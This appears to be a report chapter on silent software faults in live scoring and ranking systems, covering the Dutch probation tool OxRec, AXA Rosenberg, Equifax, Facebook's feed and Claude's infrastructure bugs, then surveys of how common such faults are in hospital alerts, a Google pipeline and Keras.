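The faults left much of the information in the scores intact, with 78.8% of the combinations keeping the right category for general reoffending. If the software had shuffled the scores at random, a third would have done so, assuming the three categories were equally common. This comparison is rough, because a very uneven split between the categories would raise the figure expected by chance.

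The effect on ranking is harder to judge, because nobody has calculated an AUC for the faulty version. The swap harmed comparisons between people who had been detained and people who had not, but it should have done little harm to comparisons within each group. If the two formulas differ only by a constant, two people who had both served a year in prison would still appear in the right order.

As a rough illustration, suppose half of the service's clients had been detained. About half of all comparisons between a reoffender and a non-reoffender would then pair someone who had been detained with someone who had not. If the swap made the scores no better than chance at ranking those mixed pairs, and the other pairs kept the AUC of 0.68 from the Dutch test, the overall AUC would be 0.59. That is within the range of 0.5 to 0.6 that the inspectorate labels "non-predictive". The real figure could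 be higher, or it could be lower if the gap between the formulas was large enough to put most of the mixed pairs in the wrong order.

### Why nobody noticed

Researchers at a well-known university had developed OxRec, published its formulas and tested it on Dutch data, so the probation service had reason to think that the model had passed its tests. Those tests were done before the service had the formulas programmed into its own case-management system. The service's software tests were not good enough to reveal that the programmed version differed from the published one. Working out a few cases by hand from the published formulas would have exposed the swap.

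The service did not repeat the validation after the launch either. It had no plan for periodic checks, and no person or committee was responsible for the algorithms. Its limited expertise was spread across the three organisations that make up the service. In *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*, a waarmaarraar.nl news report on the findings, Arjen Schmidt of the inspectorate likewise explains that nobody checked the systems and that the organisation lacked the knowledge to use them responsibly.

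Outcomes did little to reveal the errors, because the prediction covers up to two years and probation officers often never learn whether a person has reoffended. The service saw OxRec partly as a remedy for this lack of feedback. The algorithm was meant to give officers objective information about similar people to compare with their own views, so staff were checking their judgements against a faulty score.

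Training encouraged officers to trust OxRec. An internal podcast told them to take it seriously and said that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It recommended using both, but an officer who believed the comparison had little reason to trust her doubts about a strange score. The podcast also said that if OxRec gave a low risk and the officer thought it was medium, she could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below the cut-off and adjust her judgement accordingly. In the simulation, the average error for general reoffending was about five points, so being one or two points from a cut-off meant very little.

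The screen showed officers the percentage and the category but not the coefficients, so they could not see which characteristics had raised or lowered a score. The same organisation used three other tools, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, to assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. These tools award whole points for each answer, add them up and show the points to the officer. The inspectors found no mistakes in the code that calculates each tool's score, although the software lacked the combined score specified in the manuals. Simple sums are easier to program and check, which may explain the difference, but three tools are too few to prove it.

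The service had never validated any of those tools itself, and its documents contained no Dutch validation of STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007. The tools' code was sound, but there was little evidence that they worked on Dutch offenders, whereas OxRec had a validated model and faulty code. Checking only the code or only the validation would have missed one of these problems.

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. Members of parliament asked questions, and the minister replied that the score reflected social and economic status. The debate was about which characteristics the tool should use, and the swapped formulas stayed in place for another five years. No one had reported that the numbers were wrong when the inspectors chose to examine the probation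 service. They chose it because of such concerns about discrimination and because the scores could have serious consequences.

Officers' reliance on the score is less clear than the training material suggests. Their final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024, but the inspectorate could not tell how often they would have reached the same view without it. The inspectors interviewed only five officers. Some said the tool counted as much as their own assessment, meant they had to think and explain less, or could settle a doubtful case. Others said they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could depart from the score. A 2021 VU Amsterdam study cited in the report found that OxRec and a person's criminal record had the most influence on the final judgement. The researchers did not consider OxRec decisive overall, but it was the strongest single factor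 for violent reoffending.

### From the warning to the suspension

In July 2025, the inspectorate told the heads of the three probation organisations about its first findings and the risks of OxRec. The ministry heard at about the same time, according to Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a written exchange between a member of parliament and the responsible minister. The service repaired the swap that autumn. The ministry received the final report in December, and the service suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public.

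Officers had kept using OxRec for about seven months after the warning. At the rate of the previous two years, that would mean roughly 25,000 more scores, some calculated after the swap was repaired. When asked why the service had not stopped sooner, Van Bruggen said that suspending the tool affected many officers' daily work and that new working arrangements took time to prepare. The inspectors had called it logical to repair the faults as soon as possible and to suspend OxRec if that could not be done quickly. But they had not studied how a suspension would affect the work, and the service had told them that the consequences would be very damaging.

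During the suspension, officers have continued to estimate the risk of reoffending from their own structured assessment. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a note prepared for the minister a week before publication, says that a second officer or a discussion among colleagues could safeguard quality in the meantime. The service was therefore relying on human judgement, which its podcast had compared to a coin toss. Neither the note nor the podcast included a measurement of how well officers predict on their own.

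The service intends to bring OxRec back after checking the whole implementation and making all the improvements. The ministry promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. As of early October 2026, it is unclear whether officers are using the tool again.

### What is known about harm

Because of the swap, people who had spent six months or more in detention tended to get scores that were too low, and people who had never been detained tended to get scores that were too high. A score that is too low can contribute to early release or light supervision for someone who then commits another crime, while one that is too high can contribute to a harsher sentence or stricter conditions than the person needed.

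OxRec's percentage and category appear in every probation report that uses it, and the inspectors found references to its predictions in 97 published court rulings. Only some Dutch rulings are published, so the total must be higher. A reference does not show that the score changed the decision. In Welingelichte Kringen's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*, a spokeswoman for the Council for the Judiciary says that judges weigh all the facts and that probation advice is only one of them. According to the ministry's internal note, the advice as a whole does influence decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

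No one has shown that a wrong OxRec score changed a particular sentence. A member of parliament asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably been punished too harshly because of algorithmic estimates, and the minister answered no (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). The minister referred to the ministry's earlier letter, which states that it is impossible to establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice, because their judgement cannot be reconstructed. If such cases cannot be identified, the absence of known ones is weak evidence that there were few or none.

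The inspectorate notes that the service could have used the data it had collected since 2018 to retrain OxRec. If those data include the answers that officers entered, the service could also recalculate the scores with the correct formulas. This would show how many real people had been placed in the wrong category, and whether it was too high or too low. Linking the results to later convictions would give the missing AUC for the faulty version, although the advice and the sentences may have changed who reoffended. In answers to parliament, the minister promised a programme of improvements but did not mention such a recalculation.

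## Company and regulator reports from finance, social media and AI services

Companies often have more data for checking their software than the Dutch probation service had. A fund manager knows its returns every day, and a social network counts every view. Silent faults have still lasted for weeks or years at the money manager AXA Rosenberg, the credit bureau Equifax, Facebook, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. None of these faults reduced a company's output to chance, and their effects were hard to recognise because returns, credit scores, views and written answers all vary for ordinary reasons.

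### A risk model that stopped counting industry risk

AXA Rosenberg let a computer model choose its clients' investments largely without human intervention. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011) describes the model's three parts. The Alpha Model rated companies on their earnings and valuation. The Risk Model estimated how risky each share was, separating risks specific to one company from "common factor" risks that affect many companies, such as those of an industry or a country. The Optimizer balanced the ratings against the risks and recommended a portfolio. The firm settled with the Commission without admitting or denying the findings.

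In April 2007 the firm put a new Risk Model into use. Some of its components sent figures to the Optimizer as percentages and others as decimals, so a risk of 5% could arrive as 5 or as 0.05. The Optimizer was supposed to convert the decimals, but the two programmers who connected it to the Risk Model made a coding error that prevented the conversion. As a result, the Optimizer gave common factor risks almost no weight.

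As a simplified example, suppose the Optimizer subtracts a share's risks from its expected return and buys the share with the higher result. An oil share has an expected return of 8, a company risk of 2 and an industry risk of 5, which leaves 1. A food share has an expected return of 6, a company risk of 2 and an industry risk of 1, which leaves 3, so the Optimizer buys the food share. If it instead receives the industry risks as 0.05 and 0.01, the results are 5.95 for oil and 3.99 for food, and it buys the oil share. A real optimiser compares whole portfolios, but the same error can make it put too much money into one industry because the concentration appears to carry almost no risk.

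The firm had run simulations before the launch, but they did not reveal the mistake, and nobody independent had checked the programmers' work. An employee found the mistake in June 2009 while testing the next version of the Risk Model. He compared it with the version in use, saw unexpected results and traced them to the missing conversion.

The error harmed 608 of AXA Rosenberg's 1,421 client portfolios and cost them an estimated $216,806,864. Nobody can observe what the portfolios would have earned with correct code, so Cornerstone Research, an economics firm that AXA Rosenberg hired, estimated how much extra common factor risk the error might have added to each portfolio each month and how much that exposure had gained or lost.

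The Optimizer still received the Alpha Model's ratings and the risks specific to each company, so the investments were far from random. Without common factor risks to weigh against them, the Optimizer probably followed those ratings more closely than its designers had intended.

Poor returns alone could hardly have revealed AXA Rosenberg's coding error. Suppose a fund's yearly return usually differs from its benchmark, such as the S&P 500 share index, by about 4 percentage points (one standard deviation), and a coding error lowers its return by 1 point a year. After two years, the fund will be 2 points behind on average. But a fund with sound code that matches its benchmark in the long run would be at least that far behind 36% of the time. It would take 64 years for the average shortfall to reach two standard deviations of the total difference over that period. The faulty code was also in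 use during the financial crisis of 2008, when share prices moved much more than usual.

Clients complained that their portfolios were overexposed to certain industries, a more specific problem than poor returns. Anyone can check for it by comparing a portfolio's holdings with its benchmark, whatever the market is doing. By early 2009 the complaints had led a group in the firm's London office to start testing the model, and by August the group was close to finding the error. The complaints would therefore probably have exposed the error even without the employee's comparison, though only after more than two years of use.

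### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores for lenders. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement with the company, Equifax had put "test code" into the live system. The code used a fixed date in calculations that needed the current date. A fixed date is useful in testing because it keeps a test case's score the same from day to day, but the order does not explain why the code contained one.

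Several inputs to a credit score depend on the date. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* names two that may have been wrong: the number of credit enquiries within one month and the age of a person's oldest account. If the fixed date was a year in the past, a four-year-old account would appear to be three years old, which would tend to lower the score. A credit application made last week might not count as recent, which would tend to raise it. The credit records stayed correct, so a person who checked their report would have found nothing to dispute.

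Equifax (2022) said that most scores did not change. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, reported in *Equifax Coding Error* (2022), citing Equifax, that the error affected about 12% of the scores based on Equifax data in that period. The share varied between lenders. A letter from Elizabeth Warren and two other members of Congress (U.S. Senate, 2022) cites a Wall Street Journal report that 18% of applicants at one big bank received wrong scores, with an average change of eight points.

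According to the CFPB, Equifax's own analysis found that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more. Equifax had told the public that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of at least 25 points. The figures are compatible because the public statement did not distinguish increases from decreases.

Randomly shuffling scores among people would have caused much larger errors than the fault did. Credit scores commonly range from 300 to 850. If their standard deviation is 90 points, the shuffle would change a person's score by about 100 points on average. Even if the fault had added a random error with a standard deviation of 25 points to every score, the wrong scores would have had a correlation of 0.96 with the right ones, and lenders could still have distinguished good risks from bad ones almost as well as before.

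Small errors matter most near a lender's cut-off. If the minimum score is 620, an applicant whose score is wrongly lowered from 680 to 655 is still accepted, but one whose score is wrongly lowered from 630 to 615 is rejected. The rejection looks normal to the lender, which, as with other selective labels, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. An applicant who is accepted at a higher interest rate also has no reason to suspect the score unless she knows what it should have been.

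Mortgage rules hid some of the errors completely, because lenders typically obtain scores from all three national credit bureaus and use the middle one. Suppose a borrower's scores are 690, 700 and 720. If the 720 comes from Equifax and drops to 705, the middle score is still 700. If the 700 comes from Equifax and drops to 675, the middle score becomes 690, so a 25-point error lowers the score the lender uses by 10 points.

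The rules also limited how far lenders had to investigate after the fault became known. Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), a letter to lenders, states that errors in the underlying report data were not "material" and that lenders did not have to reassess the loans. Loan prices would be based on the corrected scores. But a loan approved on a wrong score stayed eligible even if the corrected score was below the minimum, and lenders did not have to reconsider the decision in their quality checks if this was the only discrepancy. This protected loans made in good faith, but lenders did not have to find out which loans they would have refused with the correct scores. The letter did not cover applicants whom lenders had turned away.

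The number of people harmed is uncertain. The CFPB concluded that thousands may have received worse credit terms. Equifax later said that only a small number of those with changed scores may have received a different credit decision. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024) reports that scores fell for about 51,000 people in that state. This figure excludes an unknown number affected through "soft" enquiries, which do not appear on a person's credit report. The state asserted that some people had been denied credit or offered worse terms. Equifax settled for $485,000 and denied wrongdoing.

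Russell's *Credit Rating Agency Pays $725K Penalty* reports that about 77,000 people in New York had scores that were too low. Equifax reimbursed dozens of lenders and insurers that had compensated customers there, and also paid the state $725,000. It paid the CFPB a $15 million penalty, but the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* shows that this sum also covered failures in handling disputes and identity theft, so it can't be used to measure the damage from wrong scores.

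It is unclear whether customers' complaints exposed the fault. The Pennsylvania settlement says that the server returned "unexpected score values" and that Equifax began to investigate five days after the code change, but it does not say who noticed the values. The New York settlement requires Equifax to review error reports from its customers at least once a week. The requirement suggests the state considered such reports a useful warning, but it does not prove that Equifax had missed any in March 2022.

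The settlements deal mainly with how code reaches the live system. Pennsylvania required Equifax to review code that might affect scores before releasing it, and to train staff to keep test and live systems separate. The CFPB found another coding error from the same month, which had duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax corrected the code in April 2022 but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While removing them, it found 10,000 more duplicates that its systems had created since January 2020.

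### Demotions that Facebook's feed did not apply

Facebook's ranking software decides which posts appear near the top of a user's News Feed. It also lowers the rank of, or "downranks", some posts that the company does not delete, including those its systems predict may contain nudity or violence and those from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) describes an internal report on a fault in this downranking.

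Facebook's software failed to properly demote posts from repeat misinformation offenders, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, writes that the posts were promoted instead of demoted. Losing the demotion alone would be enough to explain the increase. If downranking normally removes 23% of a post's views, the post gains 30% when the downranking stops.

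According to the internal report, as much as half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential "integrity risks". This means that the fault could have affected those views, not that half of the posts people saw were harmful. Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the software bug but said that it had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics. The fault did not affect the deletion of posts that broke Facebook's rules outright.

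Both accounts of its size could be true. If repeat offenders received 1% of all views on Facebook, a 30% increase in their views would add only 0.3% to the total, which changes caused by holidays or news events could easily hide. Misinformation also rises and falls with the news, so even a visible surge would not necessarily be caused by the software.

The technical problem dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when Facebook's engineers saw a sudden surge in misinformation. They could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. Meta said it had detected inconsistent downranking on five occasions. Intermittent faults are hard to trace because the evidence can disappear while engineers are looking for it, and a return to normal can make the problem seem to have gone away.

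The Verge does not mention users' complaints playing any part. Users see only their own feeds and cannot know where a post would have appeared with proper downranking. They also cannot tell whether Facebook failed to recognise an unpleasant post or recognised it but failed to demote it.

This last possibility makes it hard to say how far the output was from random. The predictions about nudity or violence may have been as accurate as ever, but if the ranking software ignored them, they influenced the feed no more than random numbers would have. Users did not see a random selection of posts, because the rest of the ranking apparently kept working and the failures came and went. Measuring only the accuracy of the predictions would have missed the fault, because the problem was in how the software used them.

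### Three overlapping faults in Claude

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one of the more probable tokens at random. Answers to the same question can therefore vary in quality even when the software has no fault.

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that these first reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were more frequent and persistent, and the company began an investigation that uncovered three separate faults.

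A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text that the model can take into account at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ (2025). The routing was also "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's account on Learn Anthropic. A small share of users could therefore get poorer answers for a whole conversation while the others noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished installing the correction by 18 September.

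Another fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Anthropic's examples are Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected the models Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when the company reversed the change.

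The remaining fault was in how the software selects tokens. To avoid very improbable words, the software can draw only from the k most probable tokens, a step called top-k. An exact search for these tokens takes time, so Anthropic used an approximate method. On 25 August it released code intended to improve token selection, which exposed an existing bug in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. If the top-k step returns the wrong tokens, the best next word may be missing even though the model calculated its probability correctly. Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, had the problem for almost two weeks. According to Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), one of the faults also affected Opus 3.

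Of the three faults, only the routing error could have caused the problems that users reported in early August, because the other two did not begin until 25 August. Anthropic attributed all of the reported problems to infrastructure bugs and denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. The evidence for this comes from the company, which had a commercial interest in the answer, though it also disclosed the faults in considerable technical detail.

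Evaluations can miss problems of this size. If a working model answers 80% of a 500-question test correctly, its score has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. A fault that affects 1% of requests and makes every affected answer wrong lowers the average score by only 0.8 points. A fault that affects 16% of requests but makes only one in ten of the affected correct answers wrong lowers it by 1.3 points. Both drops are too small to distinguish from normal variation in a single run. A language model can also produce one odd word and still reach the right answer, so a test that grades only final answers may show no drop.

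To detect a fault, a test must also use the faulty part of the service. A test that sends questions directly to a correctly configured server will never encounter the routing error, however many questions it contains. A test on one type of chip provides little evidence about a compiler bug on another, and Anthropic runs Claude on three types. The company added checks for unexpected characters to its release process only after the incident.

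Users' reports were harder to interpret because the symptoms varied. Users who saw Thai characters and users whose long conversations deteriorated were describing different faults, while others using the same model had no trouble. Anthropic says the reports did not point to any single cause. They still led the company to investigate, which its evaluations had not done.

Even in the worst hour of the routing error, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers, and the answers from the wrong ones were not random text. A low rate of wrong tokens can still spoil many answers. If one token in a thousand is wrong, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one. If the software had drawn every token at random, any reader would have noticed the gibberish immediately, whereas shuffled risk scores are less obvious. No comparable measure exists of how much the poorer answers harmed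 users. The share of affected requests doesn't measure this, since an affected answer might be useless or only slightly worse.

### When the companies knew and when others found out

Companies need better detection to find faults that nobody has noticed. Once staff know about a fault, how long users keep relying on wrong output depends on how quickly the company fixes it and tells users.

| Company | Fault starts to affect output | Company notices a problem | Company corrects it | Outsiders learn the cause |
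|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | April 2007 | Early 2009; finds the error in June | September to November 2009 | April 2010, from the company |
| Equifax | 17 March 2022 | By 22 March 2022 | 8 April 2022 | About 20 May 2022, when it tells lenders |
| Facebook | October 2021 | October 2021 | 11 March 2022 | 31 March 2022, from the press |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | Late August 2025 | By 18 September 2025 | September 2025, from the company |

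Equifax continued to sell wrong scores for 17 days after it began investigating, although it may not have known at first how serious the problem was. Its public statement dates the repair to 6 April, but according to the Pennsylvania settlement, the company made only a partial repair that day and completed it two days later. Lenders then waited about six more weeks for a warning. Until then, they could not correct loans or reconsider applicants they had refused. In early August, according to the U.S. Senate letter, Equifax had still not alerted the people whose scores were wrong. There is no sign that the company denied the fault to anyone who asked.

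Facebook engineers knew for about five months that something was wrong without knowing why. Meta publicly confirmed the fault after The Verge obtained the internal report. It is unknown whether the company would otherwise have announced it. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's anti-abuse team, told The Verge that such bugs were understandable in a large system but asked how the public would know about them.

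AXA Rosenberg's error went unnoticed until June 2009, when an employee found it and wanted to correct it immediately. Within days, a senior official told him and his colleagues to keep quiet and leave the error in place until the new Risk Model was ready. When the employee asked whether to inform the firm's global chief investment officer, the official said no.

The secrecy also obstructed the firm's own checks. Throughout July and August, the London group searched for an error that colleagues in California had already found. The group learned of it only in early September, when some of those colleagues admitted that it existed. Later that month, the committee that approved changes to the model authorised the correction, but some members did not know it fixed a mistake. At a board meeting in October, a director asked about the model's poor performance, and the official replied that he was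 "not aware of significant" mistakes.

Meanwhile, the firm gave clients explanations that the official and others knew to be incomplete or false. In July it told one client that market volatility had caused the model's poor performance. In August it told another that the common factor part of the Risk Model was working. Market noise had hidden the error for two years without anyone intending it to, and the firm now used it as a cover story. The story was plausible because the market had been volatile and the error accounted for only part of the poor performance.

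An employee told the chief executive about the error in late November. The firm investigated internally from late December until mid-March. It informed the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day the regulator's examiners arrived for an inspection, and told its clients on 15 April, almost ten months after the discovery. Some clients kept losing money between June and the correction in the autumn, but the published loss is a single total for the whole period and does not separate out the losses caused by the delay.

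AXA Rosenberg repaid the estimated loss and paid a $25 million penalty. In September 2011 the SEC (2011) charged the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, with fraud for concealing the error. He settled by paying $2.5 million and accepting a lifetime ban from the securities industry, according to Courthouse News' *SEC Whacks Quant*. The SEC (2012) credited a former senior executive of the firm with substantial cooperation in the investigation.

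## Surveys and fault collections: how common silent faults are

Individual cases show that silent faults can last for years, but they don't show how many systems have one. Researchers have tried to count faults across a hospital's alerts, a company's pipeline and a software toolkit. The main counts date from 2016 to 2021, so they are evidence about older systems. Most also mix silent faults with faults that users noticed at once.

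### Missing and surplus alerts at one hospital

Hospital record systems contain rules that remind clinicians to order a test or warn them about a drug. These rules depend on the same stored data as trained risk models and can fail just as silently, though they are not trained and do not produce risk scores. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

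| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | How it came to light | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | November 2009 to February 2013 | The alert failed during a demonstration | 9,774 missing alerts |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two stray conditions to the rule | 850 days, from 2009 to 2011 | Researchers charted old alert counts | 176,708 missing alerts |
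| All reminders | A software upgrade changed how the program handled variables | A few days | Many users complained at once | 859,182 surplus alerts |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | A drug-classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | Users complained almost at once | 69,592 surplus alerts |

The researchers estimated the effects by fitting a trend to each alert's daily count in normal periods, allowing for quieter weekends, and comparing the result with the actual count. The figures are for alerts, not patients, because the same alert can appear several times for one person.

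Amiodarone is a heart-rhythm drug that can disturb the thyroid, so the hospital wants patients who take it to have a thyroid test every year. The drug's code in the system had changed, and the alert for overdue tests did not recognize the new code. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them. The fault had no effect for the first year because the alert appears only after a year of treatment. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. One of the researchers found the fault only because he had picked this alert to demonstrate the system, and it did not appear for his test patients. The hospital corrected the rule the next day.

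The team then charted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts, and the gap in the lead reminder stood out. The reminder should have appeared about 208 times a day, but it had disappeared for more than two years before coming back. Somebody, perhaps meaning to edit another rule, had added conditions on the patient's gender and smoking status without saying which values should match, so the system treated both conditions as false for every child. Neither this edit nor the later removal of the conditions was in the hospital's change log, which had no entry for the rule since 2006, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to see what had happened.

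Extra alerts were much easier to notice. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained reminders about mammograms and Pap smears. But even when users knew about a malfunction, the hospital's safety leaders and software developers mostly did not, and they were surprised by how often malfunctions happened.

### What medical information officers reported

Wright and colleagues also sent a survey to the mailing list of a professional association for chief medical information officers, who are responsible for hospital software such as these alerts. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had experienced at least one malfunction. Eleven reported four or more a year, and another eight reported at least one a year. Upgrades of the record system and changes to codes or data fields were the most common contributing factors, with 18 mentions each.

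Twenty-four of the officers had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, nine had found some through ongoing testing, and six had found some by reviewing performance reports. Only two were very confident that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and none were totally confident.

The researchers call their sample nonrepresentative, and officers who had struggled with malfunctions had more reason to answer, so the 93% is not an estimate for American hospitals as a whole. The survey results also do not separate silent malfunctions from obvious ones. A large share were probably obvious, because users reported so many of them.

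Later work suggests that other record systems have problems like those in Boston's home-made one. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including trouble with updated codes, upgrades, and rules moved between computing environments. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, added nine cases involving the way a drug enters the body, such as by mouth or through the skin. Some produced false alerts and others suppressed necessary ones. A case series like this can show that a type of fault recurs, but not what share of alerts have it.

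### Outages in a Google pipeline

The longest record for trained models comes from Google. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. They concluded that most of the outages had more to do with the pipeline being distributed across many computers than with machine learning.

Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, lecture notes for a Stanford course, reports 96 failures over 15 years, 60 of which had causes not directly related to machine learning. Her examples include scheduler errors and data from several sources being joined incorrectly. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by a Google engineer, gives 30% as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems". These percentages need not add up to 100, because Papasian and Underwood classified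 each outage separately by whether it involved machine learning and whether it involved distributed systems. Still, 30% of 96 is about 29 outages, while Huyen's count leaves 36 related to machine learning. The two accounts probably treat some mixed cases differently.

Either way, the review supports Zinkevich's warning that most problems in such systems are engineering problems. It is much weaker evidence about silent faults. An outage can be a pipeline that stops producing new models, which somebody will notice sooner or later. According to McGlohon, the review used postmortems, the reports that engineers write after an incident. Engineers can't write one for a fault they haven't noticed, so the average of about six outages a year includes only recorded outages. Underwood adds in *ML Outage Fable* (2021) that model quality is hard to monitor, so many incidents are "detected first in public".

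Huyen also reports a more relevant estimate from the chief technology officer of a monitoring company, who told her that human errors cause 80% of the "drifts" his service detects, meaning changes in the data that a live model receives or produces. These errors include bugs in the data pipeline, missing values filled in wrongly, and using the wrong version of a model. But this is one person's impression, from a company that sells monitoring. It also covers only the causes of detected changes, so we can't infer from it how many systems have a fault.

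### Silent bugs in Keras

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, by Tambon and colleagues, counted silent faults specifically. Three reviewers read 1,168 closed reports about Keras labeled "bug". They kept a report if the Keras developers had confirmed the bug, somebody could reproduce it, the program kept running despite it, and a later version had fixed it. Seventy-seven reports (6.6%) met all four criteria.

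Many of the 77 bugs would not have made predictions wrong. Fifteen only displayed misleading or garbled messages, such as a progress bar that filled the screen with equals signs. Another 23 involved wrong calculations, and the reviewers judged that 13 of these could completely change a model's results. They gave the same rating to six of the ten bugs that affected saving or reloading a model. However, the method excluded every bug that developers had not yet fixed, which may include some of the hardest to find.

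The Keras bug mentioned earlier was probably in the calculation of accuracy, although Tambon and colleagues attribute it to weights altered by saving and reloading. In their toy example, the reported accuracy at sorting four points into two classes dropped from 100% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. But the program also printed the loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answers, and the loss was still zero after reloading. A model that got half of the points wrong could not have a loss of zero, so the predictions were probably still correct.

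Tambon and colleagues also emailed 4,187 developers and advertised a questionnaire on Reddit, and received 103 answers. About 47% of the respondents had encountered a bug in saving or reloading, and 45% had encountered a wrong calculation. These shares depend on who answered and what they had noticed. One respondent wrote about wrong settings, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

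### What engineers said about monitoring

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who worked on live models for chatbots, self-driving vehicles, finance and other uses. The later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, reports that engineers worked to prevent failures by releasing changes to a growing share of users in stages, taking turns being on call, monitoring incoming data, and writing rules to block incorrect outputs.

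The engineers also complained of alert fatigue, which sets in when a monitoring system sends so many warnings that staff stop taking each one seriously. A silent fault can then go unfixed even though a monitoring tool has detected it. Over time, they had added layers of filters, checks and data transformations that were hard to manage.

Eighteen interviews can show how faults get past careful teams, but they cannot give a failure rate. The more recent *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) has the same limit. It draws on interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe, conducted between December 2024 and March 2025, about the engineering changes needed to turn a prototype into a working product.

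### How close the recorded faults came to chance

Neither the Boston investigation nor the Keras study describes a fault that made a live risk score no better than chance. Papasian and Underwood sort Google's outages by cause, which does not show how wrong the predictions became. Incorrect joins, which Huyen lists among the causes, can completely shuffle the scores, but they can also drop just a few rows and do little damage.

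Two of the Boston alerts stopped distinguishing between patients. During the antiplatelet fault, the classification service classified no drug as an antiplatelet, so the alert appeared for heart patients whether or not they were already taking one. It appeared 94,343 times instead of the expected 24,751, which suggests that only about 26% of the alerts were justified. The alert no longer helped identify which heart patients lacked the drug, but it was still better than chance across the whole hospital because it appeared only for people with heart disease.

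The lead reminder had the opposite problem and did not appear for any two-year-old. A clinician used to seeing it might have taken its absence to mean that no test was due. About 71% of the expected thyroid alerts still appeared.

When an alert appears for everyone or for no one, its daily count changes, and the charts of the 201 alerts showed both problems clearly. Shuffled scores would not change the count, so the charts would have looked normal.

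### The faults that nobody has found

A collection can include a fault only if someone found it, recognised it as a software error and disclosed it. Each step removes cases, and the first removes the faults that are hardest to notice. In the Boston survey nearly every officer had experienced a malfunction, yet Wright and colleagues found only two earlier reports of similar malfunctions in the literature, both more than 20 years old. David Bates, one of the researchers, told Health Data Management that the known cases were the "tip of the iceberg" (*Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems*).

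Even large errors may go unnoticed until someone happens to look at the outputs. The newsletter ML in Production describes an application that kept making decisions after its average prediction had shifted by several orders of magnitude. A data scientist noticed the shift while analysing old outputs.

An invented example shows how much this selection can distort a count. Suppose 100 obvious faults and 100 quiet ones begin on the same day. Each month, users find half of the remaining obvious faults but only 2% of the remaining quiet ones. After three years, a collection would contain all the obvious faults and about 52 of the quiet ones, so quiet faults would appear to make up about a third of faults instead of half. The quiet faults in the collection would have lasted 16 months on average, compared with a true average of 50 months for all 100, because the collection leaves out the 48 that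 are still running.

The bias also affects databases that rely on people to report incidents. More reports would make the estimate for detected faults more precise but would still omit undetected faults.

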